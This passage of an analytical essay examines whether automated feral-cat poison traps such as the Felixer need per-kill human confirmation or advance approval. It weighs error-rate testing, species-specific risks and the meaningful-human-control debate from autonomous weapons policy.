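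The bans rest on a view about what makes killing an animal acceptable. Live-Shot's customers made every decision a hunter makes, including whether to fire. Critics objected that the customer risked nothing, put in no effort and was too far away to finish off a wounded animal. Only the last objection applies to pest control, and it applies to both forms of authorization, because neither a distant reviewer nor a trap can finish off a wounded stoat. The phone-operated pig traps largely avoid this objection because the click only closes a gate, and a person then comes to shoot the pigs.

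### The case for deciding in advance

A reviewer who is sent a photograph knows little beyond what it shows. Someone approving a site weeks earlier can find out whether dingoes are raising pups nearby, whether koalas cross the track, and how much 1080 a bilby tolerates. CISS advises against arming the unit when there are dingo pups nearby in areas where dingoes are protected, and koalas were known to be at risk from the older Felixers. The approver can also refuse the whole project, whereas a reviewer can only refuse one kill at a time. New South Wales took two and a half years over its general approval. A trial order from NSW EPA (2020) allowed cartridges of 8 to 12 milligrams, and the agency replaced it with the present order in December 2022.

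Other people can also read an approval and object to it. Wild Justice had three published licences to challenge, but it could not have challenged the separate decisions of thousands of farmers in the field, most of which left no record. Before a trial of armed Felixers on Kangaroo Island, the local authority answered questions from a public meeting about 1080 and promised residents updates, according to Natural Resources Kangaroo Island's *Toxic trials to tackle feral cats set to begin*. The 72 hours' notice in New South Wales allows less scrutiny, because it gives neighbours time to shut their dogs in but the order gives them no way to object.

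A threshold is also more consistent than human reviewers, who tire during the night and disagree with one another. But its mistakes are just as consistent. A reviewer who can't recognize a bilby endangers the bilbies that appear on one shift, while a threshold that fails to exclude bilbies endangers them every night, at every unit that uses it, until somebody notices.

Advance approval can also be as careless as a hasty click. No official considers the New Zealand hunting permits that arrive within minutes. That may be fine for a hunter who will look at each deer before shooting, but it would be a poor way to authorize a trap, because nobody will look at each animal before the trap kills it. The argument for deciding in advance depends on somebody having used the extra time. In Australia, people clearly have used it to consider the poison, the place and the operator, but they have given less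 attention to the recognition software. A regulator could correct much of this by naming the approved software version in each authorization and requiring a new camera-only period when the version changes.

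## How much testing justifies approval in advance?

Someone who approves a device based on its camera-only record has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, and how many animals must pass the device before a low number of mistakes is good evidence. Both answers depend heavily on which animals live at the site.

### Choosing a threshold

A stricter setting spares more non-targets but also more cats. For example, the LiDAR Felixers' rule against firing at slow animals is meant mainly to protect grazing kangaroos, but it also spares some cats. Wayne and colleagues tested up to eight of these units at a time in the forests of south-western Australia between 2020 and 2023. Of the 105 cats that passed units in conservative mode, 11 escaped because they were moving too slowly (calculated from the published percentages). Nine of those were at the first site, where the researchers' own cameras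 probably made the cats stop and look.

A simple expected-cost rule gives the right threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the animal is a target, *L* the loss from letting a target go, and *H* the harm from firing at a non-target. Holding fire costs *pL* on average, and firing costs (1 − *p*)*H*. Firing is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

If a wrong firing is exactly as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 50%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95%, and if it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 99.9%. A user who sets a Multi-trap to 95% therefore in effect treats one dead weka as being as bad as 19 missed stoats.

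The rule requires a true probability, which the software's score may not be. The user can check the score against a camera-only record. If only 80% of the animals that scored about 95% were targets, the user should raise the threshold. The same score also corresponds to different probabilities at different sites, because precision falls where targets are scarce.

With a LiDAR Felixer, the manager's only choice is between conservative and standard mode. Wayne and colleagues' units wrongly identified one of 4,296 non-target animals as a target in conservative mode and 28 of 3,733 in standard mode, about 30 times the rate. When armed, they fired at 31% of passing cats in conservative mode and 42% in standard mode. The difference in errors is clear, but the 42% is only five of 12 cats, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 72%. The Sturt trial recorded far more cats and found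 a gain of about 20 percentage points, so standard mode probably hits more of them.

The number of wrong firings that come with that gain depends on how many non-targets pass for every cat. Suppose that 100 cats pass and standard mode hits ten more of them than conservative mode would. While the standard-mode units in Western Australia were armed, 137 non-targets passed for every cat, and the units fired at 0.43% of them. At those rates, the ten extra cats would come with nearly 60 wrong firings. In the armed conservative-mode trials, only 26 non-targets passed for every cat. At that ratio and the same 0.43% firing rate, the ten extra cats would come with about 11 wrong firings.

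*H* was very low for the animals in the sixty wrong firings because they all belonged to four species that tolerate 1080 well. An average adult western brush wallaby would have to swallow the contents of seven cartridges to reach the dose that kills half the animals that receive it. A tammar wallaby would need eight, a woylie (a small, critically endangered bettong) 19, and a western grey kangaroo 238. When armed units fired at four woylies, the gel hit only their tails. Wayne and colleagues recommend standard mode in these forests, except where tammars are common.

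A manager working near houses should choose differently, because earlier Felixers sometimes misclassified small dogs as targets. A 14.5-kilogram dog reaches the equivalent dose with a fifth of a cartridge.

The value of hitting one more cat, *L*, is hard to establish. Page cites a fall in cat activity of up to 49% in these trials, but that fall was at one of the four sites, and activity fell by 44% over the same weeks at a comparison site where no Felixers were running. Cat activity fell significantly relative to the comparison site in only one of the four trials, mainly because activity at the comparison site rose by 43%. At the site with the 49% fall, cats returned quickly after the units were removed. If a neighbouring cat soon replaces each dead one, a short campaign gains little from the extra firings in standard mode, which weakens the case for accepting more errors.

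### What a clean record rules out

Even a trial with no errors can be given too much weight. Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020), in *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, describe 20 Felixers that ran for six weeks in a fenced 2,600-hectare paddock at Arid Recovery, a reserve in South Australia. The units fired at none of the 1,024 non-targets that passed, including bilbies, bettongs, birds, lizards, people and vehicles.

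If the true error rate is *e*, the chance that *n* independent passes produce no errors is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *e* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the Arid Recovery result therefore rules out error rates above 3/1,024, or about 0.3%.

An error rate of 0.3% would still matter in a large network. At the rate non-targets passed the units in Sturt, about 17,500 would pass 5,000 devices each night, and the devices would fire at roughly 50 of them. The Felixers in Sturt had a lower error rate, which would produce about 12 wrong firings a night in a network of that size. But a manager who had only the Arid Recovery result couldn't have known the rate would be that low.

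The true limit is probably somewhat higher than 0.3%, because the passes were not independent. A bilby that lives beside a Felixer may walk past it 50 times, and those passes are weaker evidence than single passes by 50 bilbies. Vehicles also add to the count but provide no evidence that the unit can recognize a bettong.

| Error rate to rule out | Passes needed without an error | Nights for one unit | Nights for eight units |
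| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60 | 24 | 3 |
| 1% | 300 | 120 | 15 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 240 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,200 | 150 |

The numbers of nights in the table assume 2.5 non-target animals per unit per night, about the rate at the last of the Western Australian forest sites. A single error during testing raises the number of passes required by more than half. For example, ruling out an error rate above 0.5% then takes about 950 passes instead of 600.

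These numbers make the official camera-only periods look short. Western Australia requires four weeks, in which one unit would record about 70 non-target animals. If the unit made no mistakes, that would rule out only error rates above about 4%. A unit with a true error rate of 2% would get through the four weeks without a mistake about one time in four. Eight units would together record about 560 animals in the same period, nearly enough to rule out a rate above 0.5%. The same rules therefore provide much less assurance for a small project with one Felixer than for a project with eight.

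Rangers commonly wait for the mistakes to stop before arming a unit, which is sensible if they change something after each mistake, for instance by moving the unit or retraining the software. If they change nothing, they will eventually get a month without mistakes by luck. A unit that is wrong about 1% of animals has about an even chance of a clean month if 70 animals pass it. Rangers can avoid this problem by deciding on the number of passes beforehand and restarting the count after every change.

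### Why each species needs its own count

The 0.5% limit in the CISS guidance also appears in the cartridge's approved leaflet. Wayne and colleagues quote the formula, which divides wrong firings by non-target images, so the limit applies to passes, not species. Assessors don't count wrong firings at species with a high tolerance to 1080, such as woylies and western grey kangaroos.

An average like this can hide a high error rate for one species. In camera-only standard mode, the units wrongly identified three of 96 tammars. That is 3.1%, six times the limit. The official rate for the same trials was only 0.19% because the total included passes by many other animals. More than half of the passes were by woylies and kangaroos, which Wayne and colleagues kept in the total even though mistakes about them didn't count as errors. Leaving them out of the total as well would raise the rate to 0.40%.

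The choice of site matters for the same reason. At one site, where the researchers deliberately put units beside tammar thickets, the official rate was 1.5%, which fails. At another, in the same camera-only standard mode, it was 0.10%, which passes easily. An operator who wanted to pass could put the unit where plenty of possums walk by. A unit could also pass without any dishonesty, because a spot that is convenient for the solar panel may be one that tammars avoid.

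Counting each species separately avoids the problem but leaves few animals in each count. The table gives the counts for six species in standard mode. The limits are one-sided at 95% confidence, calculated from the counts with the exact formula where the rule of three is too rough.

| Species | Passes | Wrongly identified | Error rates above this are ruled out | Cartridges for a dose that kills half |
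| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woylie | 1,697 | 18 | 1.6% | 19 |
| Tammar wallaby | 238 | 4 | 3.8% | 8 |
| Western quoll | 325 | 0 | 0.9% | 1.2 |
| Numbat | 31 | 0 | 9% | Not given |
| Brush-tailed phascogale | 3 | 0 | 63% | 0.2 |
| Quokka | 0 | 0 | Nothing ruled out | 15 |

The poison would hardly ever kill the best-tested animal in the table. The phascogale, a small tree-climbing marsupial, would by contrast die from a fraction of a cartridge, and we can learn almost nothing from three passes about how often the device would fire at it. The case for its safety rests instead on its size. Wayne and colleagues knew of no Felixer that had classified a bird or mammal smaller than a woylie or brushtail possum as a target, and an animal that small is unlikely to block the right beams. This is a good argument because it depends on the geometry of the sensors. It would be weaker for a trap that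 relied on a camera alone, since a small animal close to the lens can look as large as a cat farther away.

The western quoll is the difficult case because it is about the right shape to be mistaken for a cat. An average adult is only just heavy enough to survive one cartridge more often than not, and a quoll under about 1.1 kilograms would be more likely to die than survive. The units made no mistakes in 503 quoll passes across both modes, which rules out error rates above 0.6%. This is decent evidence on the species that matters most, but it falls slightly short of showing that the rate is within the official limit.

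Trials with captive animals can produce more detections than forest trials can. Before the forest trials, two Felixers at Perth Zoo recorded 793 numbat passes in six nights without a mistake. That rules out error rates above 0.4% in conservative mode, if repeated passes by the same few numbats are a fair sample. The team required at least 100 detections before declaring the device safe around numbats, but 100 without a mistake would have ruled out only error rates above 3%. Zoo trials are cheap, and they seem well worth doing for any rare animal that resembles a cat before anyone loads the device with poison.

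### Three readings of the same animal

Makers of camera traps can also try to reduce errors by requiring several identifications before the device fires. The Multi-trap requires three. Errors in pictures of the same animal are not independent, so a 5% error rate per identification would lead to many more mistakes than the one in 8,000 animals expected from independent errors.

Suppose that most non-target animals are easy and the software gets only 1.5% of their pictures wrong. The other 4% of animals, such as black cats in bad light where the target is a possum, fool it in 90% of their pictures. Averaged over all pictures, the error rate is still about 5%. But the chance of three wrong readings in a row is

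0.04 × 0.9³ + 0.96 × 0.015³ ≈ 2.9%,

or one animal in 34. Nearly all of these errors come from the difficult 4%. In this example a second picture removes about a third of the errors that one picture would make, and a third picture removes only about a tenth of what is left.

The direction of this result doesn't depend on the invented numbers. Whenever some animals are harder to identify than others, the chance of three errors in a row on the same animal is higher than the cube of the average error rate. With an average of 5%, that chance ranges from one in 8,000, if all animals are equally hard, to one in 20, if the software always makes the same mistake about the same animal.

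Readings taken in quick succession are more alike. According to the manager of FTP Agriculture, quoted in the NZ Herald, the company's AT520-AI trap takes a sequence of pictures as an animal approaches and classifies each one in about a twentieth of a second. Three pictures at that pace would span 0.15 seconds, and a possum hardly moves in that time. Readings a second or two apart would differ more, and using a different kind of sensor would help more still.

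A tester can avoid the calculation by recording whether the device would have fired at each animal after all three readings, rather than how often single readings are wrong. That count reflects any tendency for errors to occur together.

### New places and new animals

The forest and Arid Recovery trials suggested that the LiDAR Felixers made few dangerous mistakes. Tasmania has native carnivores that resemble cats much more closely. In *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022) ran LiDAR units in camera-only mode at nine field sites and two wildlife parks in Tasmania and one reserve in New South Wales. They recorded 4,376 passes by identifiable vertebrates, nearly all in the less strict mode.

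The units identified Tasmanian devils as targets in 122 of 528 passes (23.1%). At the standard-mode error rate from the Western Australian forests, they would have made about four such mistakes. They identified cats as targets only about twice as often as devils.

The units made far fewer mistakes with quolls than the researchers had feared. The researchers focused on the spotted-tailed quoll because it is about as big as a cat, but the units made one mistake in 507 passes by that species and none in 154 passes by the smaller eastern quoll. Based on the photographs, Rickards and colleagues attributed this to the quolls' legs and gait. A spotted-tailed quoll has short legs, so its body tends to block the bottom sensor, and most of the quolls were running, while cats usually walked. A devil's build and gait are more like a cat's.

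Both results would have been hard to predict from a description of the device. *Felixer™ Grooming Traps For Mesoscale Feral Cat Control* (Chambers, Wayne and colleagues, 2023) describes the targeting software as a proprietary algorithm, so an outside manager can't work through its rules to see how a devil would fare and has to let devils walk past the device instead. John Read, who leads the company developing the Felixer, was one of the Tasmanian researchers, and to his credit the trial included the animal most likely to expose a flaw in the product.

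Tolerance to the poison doesn't carry over reliably either. By the two teams' figures, a western grey kangaroo tolerates about 160 times as much 1080 per kilogram as an eastern grey. One cartridge holds a dose that would kill half of eastern greys weighing 28 kilograms. The Tasmanian trial's units identified eastern greys as targets in three of 45 passes, which is too few to estimate a rate but enough to be a concern. It is uncertain how much gel a kangaroo would lick off, and Rickards and colleagues call for research on it. Still, a regulator who applied the Western Australian exemption for grey kangaroos in the eastern states could be ignoring the mistakes most likely to be fatal.

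A Felixer would probably harm a devil without killing it directly. One cartridge holds a lethal dose only for a devil under two kilograms, and young devils weigh about two and a half when they become independent. But a smaller dose can cause seizures and loss of coordination, which could leave a devil on a road or vulnerable to other devils, and the species is endangered. Rickards and colleagues suggest using Felixers on islands without devils. They used conservative mode for only one week, so they could not say whether it would spare devils.

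Reardon-Smith found that the same thing had happened less formally elsewhere. Felixers were designed for the desert. When rangers and ecologists took them to Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, and to the Queensland rainforest, they recorded firings at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. She gives no counts, but the firings show that Felixers can mistake more kinds of animals for cats than the early trials suggested.

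Natural Resources Kangaroo Island's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete* reports that in an earlier trial on the island, six units fired at 13 of the 20 cats they encountered and at none of more than 1,300 other animals. The two accounts are compatible because zero errors in 1,300 passes is consistent with an error rate of up to 0.23%, which would produce many mistakes over a few years of ordinary use. The trial also lasted only 21 days, on one farm. A koala may never have walked past, and lambs are around for only part of the year.

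Farms are poorly represented in the evidence. Peel-Harvey Catchment Council (2023) tested Felixers on farmland in Western Australia's Wheatbelt and describes its trial as one of only two on private property in the country. Lambs and farm dogs are therefore among the animals with the fewest recorded passes in front of the device, although losing them would matter a great deal to farmers.

### Testing again at every site

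Defenders of advance approval can reasonably reply that managers don't have to trust results from somewhere else. They can run the unit in camera-only mode at the site itself, where its mistakes will harm nothing. Testers used this mode to discover that the Felixer mistakes devils for cats, so no devils were poisoned in the process.

Local testing also catches faults that have nothing to do with the software. Wayne and colleagues recount an earlier study in which Felixers identified tammars and other animals as targets because a rock was blocking one of the sensors. Testing in a laboratory or another state would not have revealed the rock. Moving a unit is easier than rewriting its software, and it may reduce errors. Before arming units at their last site, Wayne and colleagues moved one away from a spot busy with woylies. The share of non-targets wrongly identified fell from 0.9% in camera-only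 mode to 0.4% once the units were armed, though the fall may partly be chance.

Camera-only results predict kills less well than they predict mistakes. Camera-only units identified 52% of cats as targets in conservative mode and 69% in standard mode, compared with 31% and 42% for armed units. A manager relying on the camera-only figures would therefore overestimate the share of cats an armed unit would hit. The researchers suspect that the same relaxed cats repeatedly walk past camera-only units and are counted as targets each time, while an armed unit kills them or frightens them away.

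The second part of the reply is that Thylation added a camera with image recognition after the mistakes Reardon-Smith describes. All the Felixer error rates given so far in this section come, or may come, from units without the camera. The newer model made no mistakes in a short trial of 601 trap-nights in the desert at Sturt, but that trial didn't test it on koalas or devils. Australian Wildlife Conservancy, which helped develop the camera, says the rate at which it misidentifies non-target animals as cats is "almost zero". An assessor can't do much with that claim without knowing how many times each species passed the device.

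Better evidence may come from the 2025–26 trial of upgraded units in the south-western forests, which Page describes. Its results can be compared with those from the earlier trials there, including the results for tammars. Bush Heritage Australia is testing another AI-equipped cat trap, called HAND, at nine sites around the country, and one of them caught its first feral cat in June 2025. Testing at nine sites should reveal more about how the trap responds to unfamiliar animals than testing for nine times as many nights at one site.

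A device with a camera still needs local tests, and may need them more than a device without one. Australian Wildlife Conservancy explains that the software learns from a database of images to tell cats from the species local to an area. For each new area, somebody therefore has to collect and label pictures of the new species there. One national parks employee told Reardon-Smith that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm".

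Reviewing the photographs is the smallest part of the testing work. In the Western Australian forests, each working Felixer recorded about three detections a night, so three months in camera-only mode would produce around 260. At ten seconds each, a person could sort them in under an hour. Identifying the animals can take longer. In 10% of detections, the Felixer's own photograph was too poor to identify the animal, and the team still couldn't identify it after checking two better cameras beside the unit.

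Most of the labour goes into keeping the unit running. The ranger whom Reardon-Smith followed in the rainforest fitted a larger solar panel and battery because so little light reached the ground. He built an aluminium stand for the soft mud, then put the unit on artificial grass to stop rain splashing dirt onto the sensors. A price per unit doesn't include any of this, and each change is a reason to check again that the device recognizes the animals.

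Testing also uses up nights on which the device could have been killing cats. At Wayne and colleagues' last site, camera-only mode accounted for 533 of 1,181 trap-nights, or 45%. Testing spares few cats where they are sparse. At the rate the armed conservative-mode units fired, three months of camera-only mode would spare one or two cats per unit. In Sturt, it would spare nearly six.

A longer test can even harm native animals if managers use cruder methods while they wait. In the same Western Australian forests, the state's most experienced cat trappers set leg-hold traps on raised platforms to keep other animals out. In 1,013 trap-nights they caught about six cats and 33 native animals, 21 of them western quolls, and four of the native animals died. Poison baits did worse, with native and other non-target animals taking at least two-thirds of them and cats taking about one in 1,000. An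 imperfectly tested Felixer would almost certainly have done the quolls less harm than either method.

That argument supports arming a Felixer early in a forest where the alternative is a leg-hold trap and the animals most likely to be hit can tolerate the dose. It is much weaker on a Tasmanian farm with devils in the paddock and no trapping under way, where taking photographs for another few months would leave some cats alive but do little other harm.

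## Does each animal's death need its own human decision?

A Felixer in Sturt National Park killed a cat wearing a satellite collar. Nobody had chosen that cat, but the managers had armed the unit to kill cats. Testing cannot settle whether they decided this cat's death when they approved that rule.

A manager who arms a Felixer is certainly responsible for the deaths it causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person knows the coin is random, chooses to rely on it and can't blame it for the result. The manager can't blame the Felixer either. But just as the person tossing the coin doesn't choose heads, the manager doesn't choose which animal dies. A defender of per-kill confirmation can therefore accept that the manager is responsible and still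 insist that each death needs its own choice. The disagreement is then about what that extra choice would add.

### Reasons to spare one animal

People who write rules can't foresee every reason to spare an individual. Devitt's *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) retells a case from former US soldier Paul Scharre. An Afghan girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. It might have been legal for a weapon programmed to kill combatants to target her. Scharre's team did not target her, and they didn't need an exception for child scouts in their orders to make that decision.

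A similar case is hard to construct for a feral cat in the desert. In the leaky zone at Sturt, the managers wanted a few cats to survive but didn't care which. The closest parallel is probably a nursing mother, since her young will starve if she dies. A reviewer might notice from a good photograph that she is nursing and refuse the kill. A manager could also disarm the devices in the weeks when most females have young. This would protect mothers whose condition doesn't show in a night picture, but it would also spare many other animals.

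The premise is therefore true, but a separate decision about each animal helps only if there is a reason to spare it that nobody foresaw and that the reviewer can see. If a family moved in last week with an uncollared cat, that is a good reason to spare the cat, but the reviewer can't see it in the picture.

Sometimes there is no right answer. An uncollared cat half a kilometre from the nearest house may be somebody's pet, and there may be no common scale for weighing the pet against the native animals it would eat. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that theorists of human control have paid little attention to cases where the reasons, once weighed, favour no single action. Software has nothing to calculate in such cases, so a person may need to choose, either for each animal or once for the whole site. If the site-wide choice is published,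 cat owners can object before the first death.

### Killing cannot be undone

Death is final, which is a good reason for care, and the rule for choosing a threshold can already account for this. A manager who thinks a wrong kill is very grave should give that error a large weight, which raises the threshold. Finality is a reason to ask a person only if that person will learn something the device missed. Someone standing beside a trapped pig does learn something new, and learns more than someone looking at the picture the software has just classified.

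Sparing a cat is also irreversible for the animals it later kills. Many people think killing is worse than failing to prevent a death, and they can reasonably give those later deaths less weight. But their view supports a stricter threshold for killing at least as well as it supports having a person review each kill.

### Who can say why this animal died?

If a Felixer fires at a bilby, people may fairly blame the manager who armed it. Philosophers call this accountability. Kozlovski distinguishes it from answerability, which belongs to whoever can explain or justify what happened. Kozlovski gives the example of Herbert, an executive who interviews and ranks job applicants and rejects one named April. Herbert can explain the rejection because he made the judgement himself. In a variation that Kozlovski takes from Baum and colleagues, Herbert rejects April because an accredited hiring system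 recommended it, and the system is biased against Black women. If nobody can see how the system reached its recommendation, Herbert can still be blamed for the rejection even though he can't explain it.

A reviewer who approves a kill after looking at the picture and seeing a cat is like Herbert before the software arrived. If asked why, the reviewer can say "It looked like a cat to me", which is a real answer even if it turns out to be wrong. Approving because the device gave a score of 97% puts the reviewer in Herbert's position after the software arrived.

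The manager can explain why anyone was killing cats on that track at all. For people who object to a cull, this is probably the more important question, and a night-shift reviewer can't answer it. Records can provide much of the rest of the explanation. From the photographs, Pedler and colleagues could attribute the firings at kangaroos to the animals' posture. That is more informative than many answers a reviewer would give, although it is available only after the device has fired.

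### What the manager already knows

The case against separate decisions begins with what the manager can predict. Someone who arms eight Felixers at Sturt for 100 nights can expect about 52 firings, roughly two of them at something other than a cat or fox (calculated from the trial's totals). The manager doesn't know which animals the devices will fire at.

The people who maintain the mechanical traps on Waiheke also can't say which stoat will enter one or when. Anyone who believes that every animal's death needs its own human decision must object to those traps too, and to all poison bait. That position is consistent, but it means objecting to most existing predator control, and it gives no special reason to worry about software.

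What the manager knows about a device depends on how well it has been tested. The mainland trials gave little sign that LiDAR Felixers would mistake so many Tasmanian devils for cats. A manager who had armed them in Tasmania because of those trials would have approved a rule, but would not have decided to poison devils in any useful sense. The firings at devils would have been accidents, or negligence if the manager could easily have tested the devices first.

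An approver's knowledge also goes out of date. Devitt compares an expert archer, who senses the wind and shoots during a lull, with a novice who shoots rashly. Only the expert has meaningful control, and even the expert's control weakens as the time between the decision and its effect grows, because the wind may change while the arrow is in the air. An arrow flies for a few seconds, but a Felixer can stand armed for months, during which lambs may be born in the next paddock. This is a strong argument for short authorizations. Per-kill confirmation shortens that time as far as possible, but a reviewer who sees only a picture of the animal may not know about the lambs.

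### Does a uniform rule spare more animals?

Adding a human reviewer to a device can't increase the number of non-target animals it kills if the threshold stays the same, even if the reviewer gets tired. The reviewer sees only the animals that the device has already classed as targets, and can only approve or refuse each kill. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the number of wrong firings unchanged, and one who refuses wrongly lets some target cats escape.

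Adding a human reviewer could easily lead to more of the wrong animals being killed if managers relax the device's settings because they know somebody is checking. At Sturt, the LiDAR units fired at passing kangaroos more than five times as often in standard mode as in conservative mode. If a manager switched to standard mode and hired a reviewer, the reviewer would have to refuse 82% of the wrong requests to match conservative mode alone. With the error rates from the Western Australian forests, the reviewer would have to refuse 97%. Both percentages rest on a handful of errors and could be well off, but they are well above the roughly 35% of wrong computer instructions that Skitka's students rejected.

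### When a click decides nothing

The US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes a weapon recommends exercises little judgement, if any, over the use of force (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). The delegation added that people can also exercise judgement through automation. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* likewise calls merely having an operator "in the kill chain" too loose a requirement, because operators have little time, see only part of the situation and tend to accept what the machine proposes.

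This objection is convincing about bad reviewing, which experiments on automation bias suggest is common, but it doesn't show that good reviewers decide nothing. The trapper who watches a sounder on a phone and waits for the seventh pig is making a decision. The objection also applies to a manager who signs an authorization without reading the test results, and that single signature may cover hundreds of deaths.

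### Meaningful human control over a trap

"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British advocacy group, used the phrase to demand that people, rather than computers, stay in control of decisions about lethal force and remain morally responsible for them. The phrase gave engineers little guidance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to make it precise by borrowing from the philosophy of free will, where John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Their account requires a system to meet two conditions, tracking and tracing.

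Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether it does so depends on how it would behave if the facts were different. In one example, software learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It seemed to make no mistakes, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

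A LiDAR Felixer can mistake a Tasmanian devil for a cat, much as an image classifier can mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. The unit responds to an animal's build, gait and speed, which distinguish cats well in the desert but not in Tasmania, where devils share them. The Sturt units also failed at tracking when they let most cats pass, but missed cats are hardly what people fear about losing control of a machine.

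The manager's reason is usually to kill only cats that hunt native animals and have no owner, but no sensor detects ownership. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest solving such problems with self-driving cars by changing the surroundings. For example, if a car can't deal safely with cyclists, planners can give it a lane without them. A manager can likewise put Felixers only where nobody keeps cats, so that a device that recognizes cats targets the ones the manager means to kill. Per-kill confirmation can also meet the condition, provided that the reviewer can see what the sensors can't.

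Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will handle them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Neither group meets the condition, so nobody is properly in control.

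A Felixer programme could end up in the same position if the maker's engineers knew where the targeting fails and the manager who signed for the poison did not. The manager doesn't need to read the algorithm, which is proprietary anyway. Kozlovski notes that the framework doesn't settle whether understanding a system means knowing its inner logic or only how it typically behaves. For a trap, knowing how it behaves around the local animals seems enough, and the manager can learn that from a long camera-only record.

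The conditions also show that a ranger has to learn this before loading the cartridges. Van den Hoven has argued that before pilots rely on a cockpit system, they must check that it will let them do what they ought to do, or have someone else check for them. A pilot who skips the check and later can't avoid a collision is responsible because of that earlier failure.

Adding a reviewer doesn't automatically satisfy tracing. A person in a distant monitoring centre may not know that the sensors confuse devils with cats, or which animals graze at the site. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite several writers who think that relying on computers weakens people's sense of responsibility. The manager could come to feel that the reviewer is making the decision, while the reviewer feels that the software is making it.

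Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether control requires a human decision close to the moment of killing. Asaro and O'Connell hold that a person must take a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. Roorda thinks that commanders keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures before they launch an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be in control from a distance in space and time, but doubt that commanders understand such weapons well enough for the existing procedures to suffice. They conclude that a robot that starts attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment, such as a modern battlefield, is outside meaningful human control. A forest is unstructured too, but a trap has a far easier task there because it never has to distinguish civilians from civilians who have joined the fighting.

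On this account, approving a rule can count as deciding the deaths that follow from it, if the approver knows how the device behaves at that site and accepts the results as their own. Meeting both conditions doesn't make the killing right. Somebody who deliberately set a trap for protected quolls could meet them, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that people can have meaningful control over a system and use it for bad ends.

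### The argument about weapons

The best-known demand for human decisions about killing comes from debates about war, and much of it concerns limits like those in a good wildlife authorization. In its May 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Sensors trigger the strike when something matches a general "target profile".

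The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, partly so that people can exercise judgement over a specific attack. It also wants these weapons kept away from civilians, and wants people to be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off.

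A Felixer authorization usually limits the target, the area and the period, and the device's ten cartridges limit the scale. The authorization falls short on supervision, since nobody at Sturt saw the photographs until later. The ICRC would therefore ask for closer supervision of a weapon aimed at an empty vehicle than the Sturt managers gave a device that kills cats. That should make anyone who thinks a cat's life matters more than a vehicle uncomfortable.

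US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh explain that the US government avoids the word "control" because it could imply constant human input. The directive relies heavily on testing and training before use, but a weapon that can't act as its operator intends should stop or seek further input. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, lists a January 2023 update to the directive.

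Governments have argued for more than a decade about international rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines. A draft from its expert group, the CCW GGE's *Rolling Text* (2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group agreed on a final report on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

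The agreement left much unsettled. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia accepted human control but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. Austria, which wanted a treaty, complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and deletions.

On 21 November 2026 the convention's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the members did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the ICRC called a missed opportunity. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were among those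 that opposed them, and any one member can block a decision.

Even the proposals of campaigners against autonomous weapons could allow machines to kill or destroy under preset rules. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and restricts the others. Such a treaty could allow a weapon that attacks only objects, within preset limits, without requiring a person to approve each strike.

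### Which of these reasons need a human victim?

| Reason for human judgement over weapons | Does it depend on the victims being human? | What it implies for a trap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user doesn't know which target the weapon will strike, or when | No | Limits on area, period and number of firings |
| People can't predict or explain the effects | No | Local testing, and records of each firing |
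| Software takes over decisions about the lives of fellow human beings | Yes | Nothing directly |
| An attacker must protect civilians and fighters who have surrendered or are wounded | Yes | Protection for non-targets, on other grounds |
| Criminal law needs a person with a guilty mind | Partly | A named person responsible for the device |

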